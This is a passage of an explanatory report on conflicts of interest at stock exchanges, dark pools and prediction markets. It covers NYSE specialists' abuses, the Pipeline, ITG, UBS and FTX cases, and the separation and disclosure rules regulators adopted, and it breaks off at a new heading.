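The investigators did little with the cases they received. In 2001, one firm explained most of 28 instances of trading ahead as "inadvertent clerical error", and the investigators accepted this without interviewing the specialist or the clerk. They did not know how the display book worked. Matching two customers took two keystrokes, while trading in between them took several more, so repeated accidents were unlikely. In another case, the investigators dropped a possible instance of interpositioning because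 it had cost the customer only $37, and they assumed that no specialist would knowingly break the law for so little.

The choice of rule also kept punishments light. One exchange rule banned trading ahead of a known customer order, but enforcing it generally required proof of intent and a referral to the enforcement division. Another rule, which limited unnecessary trading by specialists, required no such proof and let the surveillance department issue a warning or small fine itself. Staff almost always used the second rule. From 1999 to 2002, they issued six warning letters and 24 fines totaling about $17,500, and referred no cases of trading ahead or interpositioning to the enforcement division. One firm received a fine in 1996 for 28 instances of trading ahead, a caution in 1998 for 24 more, and a $1,000 fine in 1999 for another 30.

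Schonfeld (2005), the director of the SEC's New York office, said in a statement titled *In the Matter of the New York Stock Exchange, Inc* that when the exchange's staff investigated misconduct, "they didn't punish it". The exchange settled without admitting or denying the findings, but much of the evidence is hard to dispute because it comes from the exchange's own audit reports and disciplinary records.

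The SEC had to show only that the exchange knew, or should have known, that its surveillance was inadequate, not that anyone there meant to protect specialists. Intent would have been hard to prove, because the exchange could have chosen a higher threshold simply to reduce false alarms, and a $37 loss does look minor by itself.

In June 2002, the exchange discovered heavy interpositioning by one specialist. It then studied three months of trading in every stock, which it could have done years earlier, and by December it had found that the practice was widespread.

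### The outside auditor and other remedies

The SEC censured the exchange and ordered it to set aside $20 million for an outside regulatory auditor. The auditor would review the exchange's policing of everyone on the trading floor every two years through 2011. The SEC did not seek a fine, partly because the exchange had agreed to pay for these audits.

An auditor hired and paid by the exchange would have its own conflict of interest. To limit this, the order let SEC staff object to the exchange's choice of auditor and barred the exchange from using legal privilege to withhold the auditor's documents from them. The auditor had to send its report to the SEC as well as to the exchange's board, and the exchange had to publish the conclusions in its annual report.

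This last requirement addressed the main weakness of the old arrangement. The exchange's internal auditors had found serious faults as early as 1996, but the surveillance department could ignore their findings or delay acting on them. With an outside auditor, the SEC would also learn of any faults, and the public would get a summary.

The order included several more practical remedies:

- an 18-month trial of video and audio recording at the posts of at least 20 stocks;
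- records of which specialist and clerk were working at each post, and when;
- yearly training for the exchange's regulatory staff, including on how specialists had misused the display book;
- direct referral of suspected illegal trading to the enforcement division by any unit director;
- a yearly sworn statement for five years, in which the exchange's chief regulatory officer certified compliance.

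The exchange had also begun using software to block the abuse. A new function on the display book stopped a specialist's own trade if a customer's order could take its place. Specialists could override the block by claiming an approved exemption, and the SEC told the exchange to limit other overrides as far as practicable. Blocking these trades was better than checking for them on one random day a month. The exchange had separately changed its governance to require all its directors to be independent of the firms it policed.

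### Why the criminal cases failed

On the day of the order, federal prosecutors announced fraud charges against 15 specialists, and the SEC brought civil cases against those 15 and five others. Prosecutors estimated that the 15 had illegally made about $20 million for themselves and their firms.

The most important case concerned David Finnerty, who had handled General Electric's stock, among others. According to the Second Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Finnerty* (2008), exchange data presented at his trial showed 26,283 instances of interpositioning while he was the specialist, which earned his firm $4.5 million, or about $171 each. The exchange's system produced less than a sixth as many alerts for the whole floor from 1999 through 2002. The system was designed to catch trading ahead, so the counts are not directly comparable, but they suggest that it missed a great deal.

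Defence lawyers argued that specialists with seven-figure incomes had no reason to steal small sums, and that the trades were innocent mistakes. An expert witness for Finnerty calculated that the disputed trades were only 0.94% of his total trades. But his firm had profited from 95% of the disputed trades, far too often for random errors. The firm also generally paid specialists 15% to 20% of the profits they made. At that rate, $4.5 million in profits would have earned Finnerty $675,000 to $900,000. After he learned of the exchange's investigation, his rate of interpositioning fell almost to zero.

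The jury convicted Finnerty, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and the appeal court agreed in July 2008. The fraud law prosecutors used covers manipulation and deception, and they had dropped any claim of manipulation. The court held that deception requires "some act that gives the victim a false impression". Prosecutors had not shown that Finnerty communicated anything to his customers, true or false.

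Prosecutors replied that customers knew the exchange's rules and expected specialists to follow them. The court accepted that some customers may have expected this, but said the expectation had to rest on something Finnerty himself had said or done. Prosecutors also compared him to a bank teller who pockets an occasional deposit. The court answered that theft without deception is not securities fraud unless the thief owes the victim a special duty of loyalty, and prosecutors had not tried to prove such a duty.

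The court accepted that the evidence showed Finnerty knew he had broken an exchange rule and tried to cover it up, and it did not declare the trading lawful or excuse it. Its reasoning conflicts with part of the 2004 settlements, in which the SEC said some specialists had committed fraud by breaking an implied promise to limit their own trading. Because the firms settled, no court tested that theory in their cases.

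The decision undermined the other prosecutions. Twelve days later, in *United States v. Hayward* (2008), the Second Circuit reversed the convictions of two more specialists because both sides agreed that the evidence was largely the same as in the earlier case. 6abc's *Court Overturns Convictions of NYSE Specialists* (2008) reported that prosecutors had already dropped charges against seven of the 15 specialists and that two others had been acquitted. Two had pleaded guilty, and one was still at large. A judge later set aside both guilty pleas and prosecutors dropped the last case, according to the law firm Shepherd Smith Edwards & Kantas' blog post *Federal Judge Vacates Guilty Pleas Against Three NYSE Traders*. If that account is right, none of the 15 prosecutions succeeded.

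Civil enforcement recovered far more for customers than the criminal cases did, partly because it could rely on the specialists' specific duties. A rule requiring an operator to put customers first is easier to enforce than a general ban on fraud. The Finnerty ruling concerns US securities law, not AI leaderboards, but it illustrates why public promises matter. If a venue promises to treat all developers equally and then favors some, someone can prove that its statement was false.

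### Market makers without an advance look

By 2008, computers matched most orders, and the exchange had lost much of its market share to competitors. Specialists still had an advantage, because the exchange's systems showed them each incoming order before it traded. That October, the SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval to a Proposed Rule Change* (2008) allowed the exchange to replace them with designated market makers. The table compares the two roles.

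| | Specialist | Designated market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as agent for customers' orders | Yes | No |
| Gets an advance look at each incoming order | Yes | No |
| Must avoid unnecessary trading for itself | Yes | No |
| Must let customers' orders on the display book trade first | Yes | No |
| Must use its own money to support an orderly market | Yes | Yes, and must offer the best price for part of each day |

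The reform removed the privileged information and most of the restrictions that went with it. The exchange argued that a market maker who knew no more than other traders did not need to yield to their orders. The SEC broadly agreed, but noted that market makers would keep some advantage wherever people still negotiated trades on the floor.

The SEC was more worried about how the exchange would divide trades. Under the new rules, the market maker counted as one participant, each floor broker as one, and all customers off the floor together as one. Suppose a market maker, one floor broker and five outside customers all want to buy at the same price, none has priority, and someone sells 900 shares. The market maker and the broker get 300 each, and the five customers share the other 300, even if they placed their orders first. The SEC approved this part of the plan only as a trial and required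 monthly data on its effects.

Market makers lost only some of their privileged information in 2008. They could look up individual orders on the exchange's systems until January 2011, when the exchange ended the practice. The exchange then asked to restore this access, but the SEC's *Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Changes To Codify Certain Traditional Trading Floor Functions* (2012) rejected the request because the exchange had not justified giving floor traders information that others could not get. In December 2013, the SEC approved a nearly identical proposal after the exchange promised closer monitoring and a way to report misuse. Market makers could again look up individual orders by hand at their posts, but customers could choose to hide theirs.

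## What happened when trading venues competed with their own customers?

Several trading venues gave an affiliate or a few favoured customers advantages that other customers did not know about. US regulators usually punished these venues for misleading people, since the law does not forbid an operator's affiliate from trading on its venue. The table lists the main cases by year of settlement or collapse.

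| Venue | Who had the advantage | What other customers had reason to expect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, 2011 | Its own trading subsidiary | The firm had no trading desk | $1 million, plus $100,000 from each of two executives |
| New York Stock Exchange, 2012 | Buyers of its fast data feeds | No customer would get price data early | $5 million |
| Direct Edge, 2015 | Some members, including high-speed traders | The written rules described how orders worked | $14 million |
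| UBS, 2015 | Selected market makers and high-speed traders | All orders had prices in whole cents | $14.4 million |
| ITG, 2015 | Its secret trading desk | The firm traded only for customers | $20.3 million |
| ITG, 2018 | Some high-speed traders | The firm kept trading data confidential | $12 million |
| FTX, 2022 | Alameda, a trading firm with the same main owner | Alameda had no special privileges | Bankruptcy and a prison sentence for the founder |

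### Pipeline's hidden affiliate

Pipeline opened a dark pool in September 2004 for mutual funds, pension funds and other institutions that trade large blocks of shares. These investors worry that traders who learn a fund wants 100,000 shares will buy first, push up the price and sell to the fund for more. On Pipeline's screen, a stock's symbol turned orange when someone placed an order, but customers could not see the order's price or whether it was to buy or sell. A minimum order of 10,000, 25,000 or 100,000 shares, depending on the stock, made it risky to place orders just to see who responded.

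Pipeline called its trading system "predator-proof". It told its salespeople to promise "no prop desk at Pipeline attempting to game your block orders", meaning no team that traded with the firm's own money. But according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Pipeline Trading Systems LLC* (2011), a wholly owned subsidiary was on one side of trades that made up 97.5% of the volume in the first four months, and about 80% from the launch to the end of 2009.

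The affiliate tried to guess whether a customer was buying or selling, traded in the same direction on other markets, and then filled the customer's order. In a hypothetical example, a fund wants to buy 100,000 shares when the price is $20.00. The affiliate guesses correctly and buys shares elsewhere, which helps push the price up to $20.05. It then sells to the fund at $20.04. The fund pays $4,000 more than the shares cost when it placed the order, the kind of loss it had used Pipeline to avoid.

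Pipeline made the guessing easier. It sent the affiliate the orange signals as data, so the affiliate could build a database of when each stock had lit up. Pipeline otherwise offered this data connection only to institutional investors, and it refused at least one broker-dealer for fear that the firm would exploit it. Pipeline also kept each light on for a random time after an order ended, to confuse predatory traders, but told the affiliate the exact range of those times. The affiliate also influenced the minimum order sizes, and a lower minimum reduced its risk. In June 2009, Pipeline wrote to its customers that affiliates received no preferential treatment.

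Senior managers recognised the conflict of interest and tried to solve it through pay. From about May 2006, the affiliate's traders earned bonuses based on their profits, the number of shares they traded with customers, and the quality of the customers' prices. Pipeline judged quality by comparing each price with the average market price from ten minutes before the trade to ten minutes after it, which left out any earlier rise. In the example above, if the price had reached $20.05 fifteen minutes before the trade, the fund's $20.04 would have counted as a good price, a cent better than the average. The affiliate knew how Pipeline measured quality, but other customers did not.

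*SEC puts the light on dark pools* (Coffey, 2011) reports that Pipeline cited its incentives for favourable prices in its defence. The incentives were a real attempt to protect customers, but they could reward a trader for a trade that cost the customer money.

Most of Pipeline's customer contracts mentioned that unnamed affiliates might trade on its system. In 2005, Pipeline renamed its trading subsidiary to obscure the connection, after a manager wrote that the new name "should sound like a technology firm". A year later, it moved the business to a new company. Pipeline first described the affiliate in its SEC filings in March 2010. Pipeline and its two executives settled in October 2011 without admitting or denying the findings.

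### Did Pipeline's customers need the affiliate?

Operators defend affiliates as a source of liquidity, the ready supply of people willing to trade. Nobody wants to join a new venue with no one to trade with, and an affiliate can take the other side of trades until enough customers arrive. According to a Pipeline memo of June 2004, the affiliate was meant to keep the screen active and make sure that early customers could complete some of their trades.

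The affiliate's early results fit this account. It lost about $19.7 million on its trading from 2004 through 2006, which Pipeline treated as a marketing cost. But the affiliate still dominated trading long after the launch. It accounted for about 80% of volume in 2007, even though Pipeline said in June of that year that it had more than 500 customer firms. By early 2008, managers were discussing the affiliate as a potential "asset", and its trading made $18.4 million that year. Over its life through 2010, however, the affiliate cost more to run than it gained from trading.

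It is uncertain whether customers lost money overall. The SEC found that prices generally moved further from their starting point when the affiliate took part than when two customers traded with each other, but accepted that other factors may have caused much of the difference. The comparison is also relevant only if a second customer was available, and often there may have been none. The first customer would then have had to trade in another market, where the price might have moved against it too.

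The need for liquidity can justify having an affiliate, but it does not explain why Pipeline hid the affiliate or gave it better information. A market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell, can operate openly. Pipeline knew that full disclosure could drive customers away, so its secrecy protected its business by denying them an informed choice.

The secrecy also made Pipeline look more popular than it was. In March 2006, it announced a record day of 26.6 million shares and said that more and more traders were using the system. But trades between customers had fallen that day, and the affiliate's trading accounted for the whole increase.

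### ITG's use of customers' orders

ITG ran a dark pool called POSIT and described itself as an "agency-only" broker, meaning one that traded only for customers. From April 2010 to July 2011, it also ran a secret desk, Project Omega, that traded for the firm's own account. The parent company's board had approved the desk as a limited experiment, and ITG capped its open positions at $500,000.

ITG's compliance department issued memos in April and June 2010 that barred Omega from seeing customers' orders. Such a restriction is an information barrier, a set of rules and technical controls that keep one part of a firm from seeing another part's confidential data. ITG had the rules but few of the technical controls. The executive in charge of Omega also managed POSIT and the software that handled customers' orders, and he kept his access to both. At least 140 employees, including at least three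 hourly interns, could see confidential information about POSIT customers' trading.

Until December 2010, Omega read a live feed of orders from other brokers. In an example from the SEC (2015), a customer wants to buy a stock when the best quoted prices are $10.00 to sell and $10.02 to buy. Omega sees the order, buys the stock on a public market for $10.00 and sells it to the customer in POSIT for $10.02. Omega earns the two cents a share only if the customer's order is set to accept the less favourable price, so its staff worked with colleagues to make sure that orders had this setting. Omega also read a feed of customers' completed trades in other dark pools, which helped it find places to sell at a profit.

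ITG's managers learned of the feeds in December 2010, after the chief executive asked two colleagues to gather information for a board presentation. The executive who ran Omega had misled the compliance department about Omega's strategies, but he admitted using the order feed. ITG suspended the desk, reprimanded him and let trading restart within about two weeks. Omega no longer had the feeds, but he still ran both Omega and POSIT, and his team could still see customers' identities. ITG dismissed him and closed the desk in July 2011.

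In August 2015, ITG admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $20.3 million, including an $18 million penalty (SEC, 2015). The penalty was more than eight times Omega's revenue of about $2.1 million. Omega had traded some 1.3 billion shares and earned less than a fifth of a cent on each, an amount a customer would have struggled to notice.

The law firm Proskauer's summary, *SEC Sanctions Dark Pool Operator And Affiliated High Frequency Trader* (2015), presents the case as an example of how hard it is to teach compliance to programmers who may not understand securities law. That difficulty may explain some of the junior staff's conduct, but the executive had received memos stating what Omega could not see.

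ITG settled again in 2018, this time without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2018), from 2010 to 2015 ITG sent out daily lists of the 100 stocks with the most orders of certain kinds in POSIT, and told some high-speed traders that they could use the lists to find unmet demand. It also divided the pool in two without telling customers, even when they asked, and later slowed down some high-speed traders' orders.

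The slowdown may have protected other customers, but they could not consider it when choosing where to trade because ITG did not disclose it while it was in place. It ended in late 2016, more than a year after the firm's first settlement, in which ITG paid $20.3 million over a different secret.

### Features and data for some customers only

A venue can favour some customers without owning them. UBS, a Swiss bank, offered an order type that let traders in its dark pool bid in fractions of a cent, although US rules required whole cents. ThinkAdvisor's *UBS's Dark Pool Was Shady* (2015) gives the example of a trader who bids $50.002 and goes ahead of everyone bidding $50.00. On 1,000 shares, going first costs an extra $2. UBS promoted this feature almost exclusively to market makers and high-speed traders.

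UBS also offered a shield that kept some orders from trading with those firms. It was available only for orders placed through UBS's own trading software, and UBS took about 30 months to tell all its customers about it. According to the SEC (2015), its examination and investigation uncovered these practices and found that 103 employees had improper access to customers' trading data.

Direct Edge ran two exchanges. Unlike dark pools, exchanges need the SEC's approval for their rules on order types. Direct Edge's rules described one process for adjusting the prices of certain orders, but from 2010 its exchanges offered three. The SEC (2015) found that only some members had received complete and accurate information about them. Direct Edge had created one of the three after a request from a trading firm, and had asked some high-speed traders how it should work. This consultation left some members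 knowing rules that others did not, although a venue can reasonably consult the customers who will use a feature most.

In *SEC Charges UBS Subsidiary With Disclosure Violations, Regulatory Failures*, Stevenson credits the Direct Edge case to years of work by the whistleblower Haim Bodek. Stevenson's law firm represented Bodek and had a reason to emphasise his part, but someone with his inside knowledge of order types was well placed to notice that the rules were incomplete.

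The New York Stock Exchange gave some customers an advantage, perhaps unintentionally, through its data feeds. It sold its own feeds and also sent prices to a consolidated public feed. Between 2008 and 2010, two of the feeds it sold sometimes delivered prices before the public one did. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Pays SEC $5 Million Settlement Over Datafeed Timings* attributes this to a shorter path through the exchange's systems for one feed and a software fault that delayed the public data. The delay between them ranged from a few thousandths of a second to several seconds, The TRADE reported, and the exchange had failed to monitor it.

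Lynch and Viswanatha's *NYSE to pay $5 million to settle SEC market data case* quotes the exchange as saying that the SEC did not allege "any intentional misconduct". Traders with slower data were at a disadvantage either way, and the rule prohibited the head start whatever its cause, so the SEC did not need to prove intent. According to NYU Law's *New York Stock Exchange LLC*, the $5 million payment was the first financial penalty the SEC had imposed on an exchange, and the settlement also required an independent consultant.

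### Alameda's exemption from FTX's rules

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that opened in 2019. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, owned a majority of the exchange and 90% of Alameda Research, a trading firm that was one of the exchange's main market makers. In August 2022, Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, said publicly that the two companies kept their information separate and that Alameda got no special treatment. Bankman-Fried had told investors much the same, according to an SEC complaint (2022).

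The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, described in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2022) how FTX favored Alameda over other customers. FTX's software automatically sold the positions of customers who had borrowed too much, but exempted Alameda. A setting called the "allow negative flag" let Alameda trade without having the money in its account. Once, when Alameda reached its borrowing limit, Bankman-Fried had colleagues raise it to tens of billions of dollars. Alameda's orders also arrived several thousandths of a second sooner than other customers' and skipped some of the checks.

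Alameda's faster orders cost other traders a little on each trade, but its exemption from the borrowing rules put their deposits at risk. When cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022 and lenders demanded repayment, Alameda paid them with billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. FTX collapsed that November with more than $8 billion missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024.

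The CFTC believed that one FTX company, a US derivatives exchange registered with the agency, had kept its customers' assets properly separate. Registration may have helped, but FTX had bought the exchange only in October 2021, so the exchange may simply have kept the controls it already had.

### Affiliated market makers on prediction markets

Kalshi and Polymarket, prediction markets where people bet on AI rankings as well as sports and elections, now face the same question. Kalshi's affiliate, Kalshi Trading, offers bets to Kalshi's customers. The *Hallman v Kalshi complaint* (2025), a proposed class action, alleges that Kalshi falsely presents itself as a neutral exchange between independent people while its affiliate acts as the house. Another lawsuit quotes a co-founder as saying "Kalshi doesn't win when our customers lose", according to *Class Action Lawsuit Claims Kalshi Illegally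 Runs Online Sports Betting Platform*.

Kalshi co-founder Luana Lopes Lara called the allegations false. She said the affiliate receives no preferential treatment, according to Crypto News Australia's *Prediction Market Kalshi Hit With Class Action Alleging Illegal Sports Betting*. InGame, a betting news site, quotes her as saying that affiliated market makers are common and regulated and help provide liquidity. She also said the affiliate was not profitable.

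If Kalshi's trading affiliate made no profit, that would weaken the claim that Kalshi makes money from its customers' losses. But Pipeline's affiliate lost money for years before it made $18.4 million in a single year. The finances of Kalshi's affiliate are also little evidence of whether it gets better data or faster access than other traders. Finding that out would require an inspection of Kalshi's systems.

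Polymarket was recruiting its own market-making team in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Builds In-House Trading Team as It Re-Enters the US* (2025). Polymarket declined to comment.

Most ordinary users of Kalshi compete against professional traders and have lost about half a billion dollars in total since its launch, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026). These losses do not show that Kalshi's trading affiliate cheated anyone. Davis-Diver notes in *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (2026) that Kalshi also aggressively courts outside trading firms and hedge funds, so users would still face skilled opponents if the affiliate closed.

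The CFTC had cleared both venues to operate by the end of 2025. The framework it proposed for prediction markets in June 2026 did not limit affiliates. PTG (2026), a group that represents trading firms, asked for "strict limits on internal or affiliated market makers". Such limits could bring more business to independent trading firms, so PTG also has an interest in the outcome. In August, CFTC chair Michael Selig said rule changes for these exchanges would come soon, according to *CFTC Rethinks Rulebook for Prediction Market Era* (2026).

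InGame reports that the CFTC has since proposed allowing affiliated market makers on certain conditions. An "order subordination" rule would put an affiliate's orders behind those of other traders. Exchanges would have to disclose the affiliate and its restrictions in full and in plain language, without sending readers to another document. The CFTC also asked whether it should limit affiliates to genuine market making. Selig said the proposals would improve the markets' integrity without being too burdensome.

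The disclosure rule would have been a real change for Pipeline's customers, whose contracts mentioned only unnamed affiliates. Order subordination resembles the New York specialists' old duty to let customers trade first, and it too would depend on monitoring. Subordination alone would not stop an affiliate from using customers' data the way Omega did.

### Patterns across the cases

Regulators drew most of their evidence from false or incomplete statements by the venues and their executives. Pipeline had denied having a trading desk, ITG had said it traded only on customers' behalf, and FTX's executives had denied that Alameda had privileges. The criminal case against the specialist David Finnerty failed because prosecutors could not identify any such statement by him.

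In each of the three cases with an affiliate or a secret desk, one person had a legitimate reason to work on both the venue and its trading operation, so a written barrier between them could do little. Pipeline's director of research was the main designer of the dark pool, then managed the affiliate and traded for it until May 2006. During that time, he received customers' names and the details of their orders, usually after the trades. ITG's executive ran both POSIT and Omega, and Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and Alameda.

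The penalties were not proportional to what the venues had gained. ITG's first penalty was many times Omega's revenue, while Pipeline paid $1 million after its affiliate had made more than $32 million from trading in three years, before expenses.

Customers seldom uncovered the advantages themselves. The facts came out through an internal inquiry at ITG, an SEC examination at UBS, a whistleblower at Direct Edge and the collapse of FTX. Even if Pipeline had filed an honest report with the SEC in 2004, its customers would not have seen it, because dark pools' reports to the agency were confidential until it adopted a public form in 2018.

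## What separation, disclosure and audit rules did finance adopt, and did they work?

The rules US regulators and exchanges adopted forbid only a few conflicts of interest. For example, a broker usually cannot own more than a fifth of an exchange on which it trades. Most rules leave the conflict in place and require the venue to disclose it, keep records or submit to outside checks. Evidence that the rules helped customers is patchy, because several changes often came at once and nobody can observe the abuses that a rule prevented.

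| Rule | Failure it addresses | Effect on the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on a member's ownership and votes | An exchange might go easy on a broker that controls it | Bans large stakes, allows small ones |
| SEC approval before an exchange affiliates with a member | An exchange might favour its own broker | Bans the tie unless the SEC agrees |
| Separate regulatory staff, and FINRA | Exchanges police their own customers | Reduces it |
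| Extra monitoring of an exchange's own shares | An exchange might not enforce its rules on itself | Allows it, with outside checks |
| Information barriers | Staff might trade on customers' confidential orders | Allows the tie, bans the misuse of data |
| Form ATS-N | Dark pools hid affiliates and unequal treatment | Reveals it |
| Reports on execution and routing | Customers could not compare brokers and venues | Reveals some of its results |
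| Audit trail and examinations | Nobody looked for abuses | Leaves it, but helps regulators catch misconduct |

### Limits on owning an exchange

For most of its history, the New York Stock Exchange belonged to the brokers who traded on it. In the 2000s, exchanges became companies with outside shareholders, and a single broker could in principle buy control of the exchange that regulated it. That broker could then tell the exchange to overlook the broker's violations, or the exchange's staff might treat the broker leniently without being told to.

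Four months after the last specialist firms settled, the SEC (2004) proposed rules for all exchanges. No broker could own or vote more than 20% of an exchange it belonged to. A majority of directors would have to be independent, as would everyone on the committees for nominations, governance, audit, pay and regulation. Exchanges would also have to disclose their ownership, finances and regulatory work publicly every year, and send the SEC quarterly reports on their investigations and enforcement. Such reports might have exposed the New York exchange's weak policing much earlier.

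The SEC reasoned that a conflict exists when an organisation "both serves the commercial interests of and regulates its members or users" (quoted in Seligman, 2005, *New Statutory Self-Regulatory Organization*). ICI, a trade group for investment funds, supported several of the proposals.

The SEC never adopted these limits as general rules. It is unclear why, but one likely reason is that it could impose similar limits one exchange at a time, because exchanges need its approval to change their rules. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange, Inc.; Order Granting Approval* (2006) let the New York exchange merge with Archipelago, an electronic rival. The new parent company's charter barred any shareholder from owning more than 20% of the company or casting more than 10% of the votes. Other exchanges commonly limit each member to 20%.

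It is hard to tell whether the caps have prevented any abuse, because there are no exchanges without caps for comparison. The caps also do not address interests that several owners share. Nine banks, brokers and trading firms founded MEMX, an exchange that opened in 2020. None of them could control it alone, but together they could favour rules that suited large trading firms.

### When an exchange owns a broker or lists its own shares

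Since the merger, the New York exchange's rules have barred it from owning a stake in any of its members without the SEC's approval. The question arose immediately because Archipelago owned a broker that sent customers' orders to other exchanges. The SEC has allowed exchanges to keep such brokers provided that a self-regulatory organisation independent of the exchange oversees the broker, customers are free to use another one, and the broker does not exploit early knowledge of changes to the exchange's systems. The last condition forbids the kind of advantage that Pipeline's affiliate had from knowing how the dark pool timed its signals.

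Pipeline did not need permission for its affiliate because it ran a dark pool, a type of alternative trading system. The SEC's *Current Regulatory Model for Trading Venues and for Market Data Dissemination* (2015) explains that, unlike exchanges, these systems do not have to submit their rules for approval or meet the legal ban on unfair discrimination. Only systems that handle at least 5% of the trading in a stock must set written standards for access and apply them fairly. Regulators accepted lighter rules in 1998 to encourage new kinds of venue. In the first half of 2015, 44 alternative trading systems handled almost 15% of US share trading.

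An exchange that lists its own shares has a different conflict, because it must decide whether it meets its own listing standards and whether to remove itself if it does not. The New York Stock Exchange's parent company listed there in March 2006. Under rules adopted for the merger, the exchange's regulatory staff had to report to the SEC every quarter on the company's compliance and on trading in its shares, and an independent accounting firm had to review compliance once a year. These checks have seldom been seriously tested, because a large, profitable exchange company rarely comes close to breaking a listing standard.

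### Splitting regulation from business

The New York Stock Exchange separated its regulatory staff from its business in 2003, before the SEC proposed that every exchange do so. Its chief regulatory officer began reporting to a committee of independent directors instead of the chief executive. The exchange described the result as "functional separation, yet pervasive communication" in a filing reproduced in the SEC's *Self-regulatory organizations; proposed rule changes*. A later merger added shareholders who expected profits and might resent spending on regulation, so the exchange moved its regulatory work into a non-profit subsidiary.

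In 2007, the New York Stock Exchange's regulation of brokers merged with that of the National Association of Securities Dealers to form FINRA, a self-regulatory organisation that does not run a stock exchange. FINRA therefore has less reason than an exchange to be lenient with a broker that brings in a lot of trading. Brokers still pay its fees and hold some of its board seats, so some conflict remains.

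Exchanges remained legally responsible for policing their own markets. The New York Stock Exchange hired FINRA to watch trading there in 2010 but took back much of the work in 2016. Markets Media's *FLASHBACK FRIDAY* calls the arrangement "a hybrid form of semi-self regulation", in which the SEC supervises exchanges that largely manage their own affairs.

It is hard to tell whether this reform reduced the specialists' abuses, because the settlements, the blocking software and the end of the specialist's role all came within five years of it, and any of these could have had that effect. Between 2008 and 2010, the exchange released price data to some customers early, which shows one limit of the split. Regulatory staff who concentrate on the members may miss violations by the exchange itself.

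### Information barriers

Dark pools have had to protect customers' confidential trading information since 1998. Sidley's *SEC Adopts New Disclosure Regime for NMS Stock ATSs* (2018) notes that the SEC now requires them to put their safeguards in writing. An examiner can then compare the written safeguards with what staff do. But ITG had written memos, and its secret trading desk still had access to customers' orders.

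Dark pools rarely separate their staff completely from the rest of the firm. Viani (2019), in *The "Company" You Keep*, reviewed the first public filings from 31 dark pools and found that all but three relied on employees who also worked for other parts of the firm. He argues that building separate systems can cost too much and that customers should instead ask operators to justify each person's access. Viani worked for Liquidnet, which ran two of the pools, so he had an interest in recommending the cheaper option. But a small firm may have only one team that understands its trading software, and keeping that team away from live orders could make faults harder to fix.

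### Form ATS-N: what dark pools must reveal

In 2018, a public form called Form ATS-N replaced dark pools' confidential reports. It applies to alternative trading systems that trade exchange-listed stocks. By the time of the change, the SEC had brought 12 disciplinary cases against alternative trading systems. According to Sidley, nearly all involved giving customers unequal information or features, or misusing their data.

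Part I of the form has ten items of basic information about the operator. Part III has 26 items on how the venue works, such as its order types. Part II has seven items on conflicts of interest. The table shows what an operator must disclose under each of those seven, and the answers Viani counted in 2019.

| Item | What the operator must disclose | Answers from 31 dark pools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether its own trading desks can use the pool, and whether they get the same services as customers | 23 allowed it, and 11 of those provided different services |
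| 2 | The same for affiliates | 25 allowed it, and 9 of those provided different services |
| 3 | Whether customers can refuse to trade with the operator or its affiliates | 18 let customers avoid the operator, and 17 let them avoid affiliates |
| 4 | Arrangements with other trading venues for access to the pool | 16 had one |
| 5 | Other products that connect to the pool | 30 had some, and about two-thirds of those varied the terms |
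| 6 | Which shared staff and outside suppliers can see confidential data | 28 used shared staff, and 30 used outside suppliers |
| 7 | Safeguards for confidential data, and whether customers can agree to wider sharing | About half let customers agree to it |

Some brokers gave their affiliates less direct access than other customers had, so a difference in service is not always an advantage. The answers to Item 3 are more worrying, because Viani's tables show that seven pools let an in-house desk or an affiliate trade but gave customers no way to avoid trading with it.

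Pipeline would have had to name its affiliate under Item 2 and say whether the affiliate had agreed to supply orders, which was the affiliate's stated purpose. In 2019, only one of the 31 pools, Ustocktrade, reported such an arrangement. An operator could still lie on the form, but the SEC could then punish the false answer without first finding a misleading advertisement or sales pitch.

The form does not forbid any of the arrangements it covers. Brett Redfearn, then head of the SEC division that oversees trading, said the agency would mainly check whether the disclosures were sufficient, not judge the merits of the venues (Markets Media, *Dark-Pool Operators in Spotlight*, 2018). The agency could also act if a filing revealed a breach of the law, but customers have to decide whether a lawful conflict is acceptable.

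They may find this difficult. A year later, Redfearn encouraged people to look at the forms but conceded in Markets Media's *Form ATS-Ns Shed Growing Light on Dark Pools* (2019), "I'm not saying they are the easiest to read". A pension fund with a full-time trading team can compare 31 filings, but a small fund may rely on its broker, which may own one of the pools.

The SEC also proposed making operators file copies of the materials they gave to customers. The Investment Lawyer's *SEC Adopts Significant Changes to Reg ATS* (2018) reports that the agency dropped the idea after objections about confidentiality and competition. With those materials, anyone could have compared what a dark pool told its customers with what it told the SEC, and might have spotted false claims like Pipeline's.

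The form has probably made it harder to hide an affiliate, but its effect on the prices customers get is unclear. *When A Market Is Not Legally Defined As A Market* (Topbas and Ye, 2023) used the forms to report that 20 of 29 trading systems had hedge funds as customers and 21 had firms that trade with their own money. A fund worried about trading against such firms can now check before it sends an order.

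### Reports on trading results

Other rules require trading venues to publish monthly reports on the quality of their trades, including prices and speed, and brokers to publish reports on where they send customers' orders. In late 2018, the SEC gave institutional investors the right to ask their brokers for detailed reports on their own orders. Customers can use these reports to spot poor results even if they don't know who owns a venue.

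Publishing more data does not always help customers. From May 2014, FINRA required alternative trading systems to report their weekly volume in each stock. In April 2016, it extended the rule to dealers that trade outside exchanges without running such a system. Topbas and Ye found that the reports raised trading costs on the alternative trading systems by 12.8% but reduced them at the dealers by 11.7%. Orders traded faster at both.

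They attribute the difference to how each kind of venue can treat its customers. The reports showed everyone which venues were busiest, and better-informed traders moved there. Trading against them is costly because they tend to buy just before prices rise and sell just before prices fall. Dealers could refuse their orders, but the alternative trading systems had to match orders by fixed rules. The reports covered trading volume, not conflicts of interest, so the results do not show that Form ATS-N does harm. They do suggest that a regulator should consider who is best placed to exploit each new disclosure.

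### Do brokers that own dark pools serve their clients worse?

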